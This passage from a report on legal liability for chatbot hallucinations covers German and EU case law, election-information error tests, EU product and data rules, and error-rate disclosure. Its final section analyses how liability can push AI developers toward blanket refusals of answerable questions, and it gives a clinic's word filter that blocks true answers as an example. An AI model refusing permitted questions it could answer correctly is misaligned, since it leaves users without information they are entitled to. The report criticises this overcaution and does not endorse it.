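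The overview in the Munich case gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so the ruling leaves some doubt about what a prominent warning would have changed. A warning also matters more for some victims than for others. Riehl could read ChatGPT's warnings and had reason to distrust the answer. The publishers weren't reading the overview themselves, and a warning to a potential customer might not have repaired the publishers' reputation.

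A court that accepted a general warning as a complete defense would encourage developers to add one and change nothing else. The Georgia and Hangzhou courts also considered the companies' efforts to reduce errors and the lack of harm, so neither relied on a warning alone.

### Chatbots and the midterm elections

A dispute over voting information shows how hard it can be to decide who should have prevented an error. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested before the November 2026 US midterms. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

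Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, a company that builds a voting guide on Claude needs to add its own safeguards, and Anthropic needs to tell it which ones are missing. The nonprofit's explanation would mean that the problem also affects a product Anthropic fully controls. Publishing error rates for the same questions on both interfaces would help show which explanation is right.

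Liability is unlikely to settle who should fix hallucinations. A voter who misses a deadline because of a false answer has lost something important but usually no money, and would struggle to prove that the chatbot was the reason. Many small harms like this can go without a lawsuit even when the developer could have prevented them cheaply. In this case, one inexpensive precaution is for the product to send voters to their election office's website.

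### European rules on products and personal data

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if the claimant doesn't prove fault. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

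The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers or Moffatt. A person injured by false medical advice would have a better claim, but the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and that distinction would be difficult to overcome.

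The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a hallucination is also just bad information. An injured user could reply that a chatbot generates its advice rather than just carrying it as a newspaper does, so the fault lies in how the software works. Courts have yet to decide between these arguments under the new rules.

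Disclaimers would be a weaker defense here than they were in Georgia. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Many countries allow a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but hallucinations are too well known for this defense to help much.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for reputational harm and financial loss therefore still depend mainly on national law, as the German cases did.

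The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to demanding accuracy. Personal data must be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. But the law protects only people, and the Munich judges declined to apply it because the publishers were companies.

It is also unclear how a developer should correct a model that has no single record of a person. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. The case resembles the birthday example in Kalai and colleagues' theory. A model that abstained when it didn't know the date would avoid the error without blocking other information.

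### Whether anyone must publish error rates

No general rule in the EU or the United States appears to require chatbot developers to publish how often their chatbots give false answers. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring the instructions for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. General chatbots aren't normally classed as high-risk. The requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

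In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance in 2024 that lists "confabulation", its word for hallucination, among the risks of generative AI. The guidance recommends testing for it but is voluntary. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but these cover catastrophic risks, not everyday wrong answers.

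This gap makes negligence harder to judge. To decide whether a developer took reasonable precautions, a court needs to compare the developer's error and abstention rates with those of other developers. These figures could also be evidence against a developer that had built a more cautious model but then released a less cautious one without a good reason.

### Whether liability leads to blanket refusals

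Developers can reduce their legal risk by refusing whole categories of questions, including ones that their models would answer correctly. The formula for confidence thresholds shows when this would pay. Let *v* be what a company earns from a correct answer and *d* the damages it expects to pay for a false one. If refusing costs nothing, the company should answer only when the probability of being right is above

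d/(v + d)

Suppose a correct answer earns the company 1 cent and a false one costs it €1. The company then gains from answering only if the answer is more than 99% likely to be correct. But if a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the user and the company together, they gain from any answer that is more than 67% likely to be correct. The company will refuse many questions that it would be better to answer, because it pays for the errors but receives little of the benefit. It might refuse almost all questions about named people and crimes, where damages could be far higher.

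A company whose assistant refuses questions may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant answers more. Liability can push the company toward refusing, so the two pressures may partly balance. The risk of excessive refusal is greatest where a question brings in little money but could lead to a large claim.

The legal standard also affects how much reason a company has to refuse to answer. Strict liability for every falsehood gives it the most reason. Negligence gives it less, because a company that has taken reasonable precautions isn't liable for the remaining errors, but a court that sets the standard too low will leave many preventable errors in place. The Munich judges considered a compromise in which Google would have to check an answer only after somebody complained. They didn't need to decide on it, since the publishers had complained and Google hadn't checked. Under such a rule,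 a company could answer freely and correct particular claims after complaints, but the first victims would bear the harm until then.

Correcting an error doesn't require refusing to answer. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business. Google attributed the change to machine learning. Whatever produced it, the new text was more useful than no answer because it addressed the confusion that had caused the error.

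The Hamm clinic made a cruder repair, using a filter to block the word "specialist" from its chatbot's answers. But the clinic's website had at some point advertised some of its other doctors, a few of whom had since left, as specialists. A patient who asks about one of them may now be unable to get a true answer from the chatbot. The clinic could have connected the chatbot to a list of its doctors' qualifications instead, but the word filter was enough to stop the false claims.

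Regulators can limit refusals as well as errors. China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, known as TC260-003, include a set of questions that a model should answer, and allow it to refuse no more than 5% of them. The requirements are mainly about prohibited content, not hallucinations, and a fixed limit could push a model to guess when it can't answer correctly. A better test would count a refusal as a failure only when the model could have answered correctly. That requires measurements of errors and abstentions that developers don't yet have to publish.
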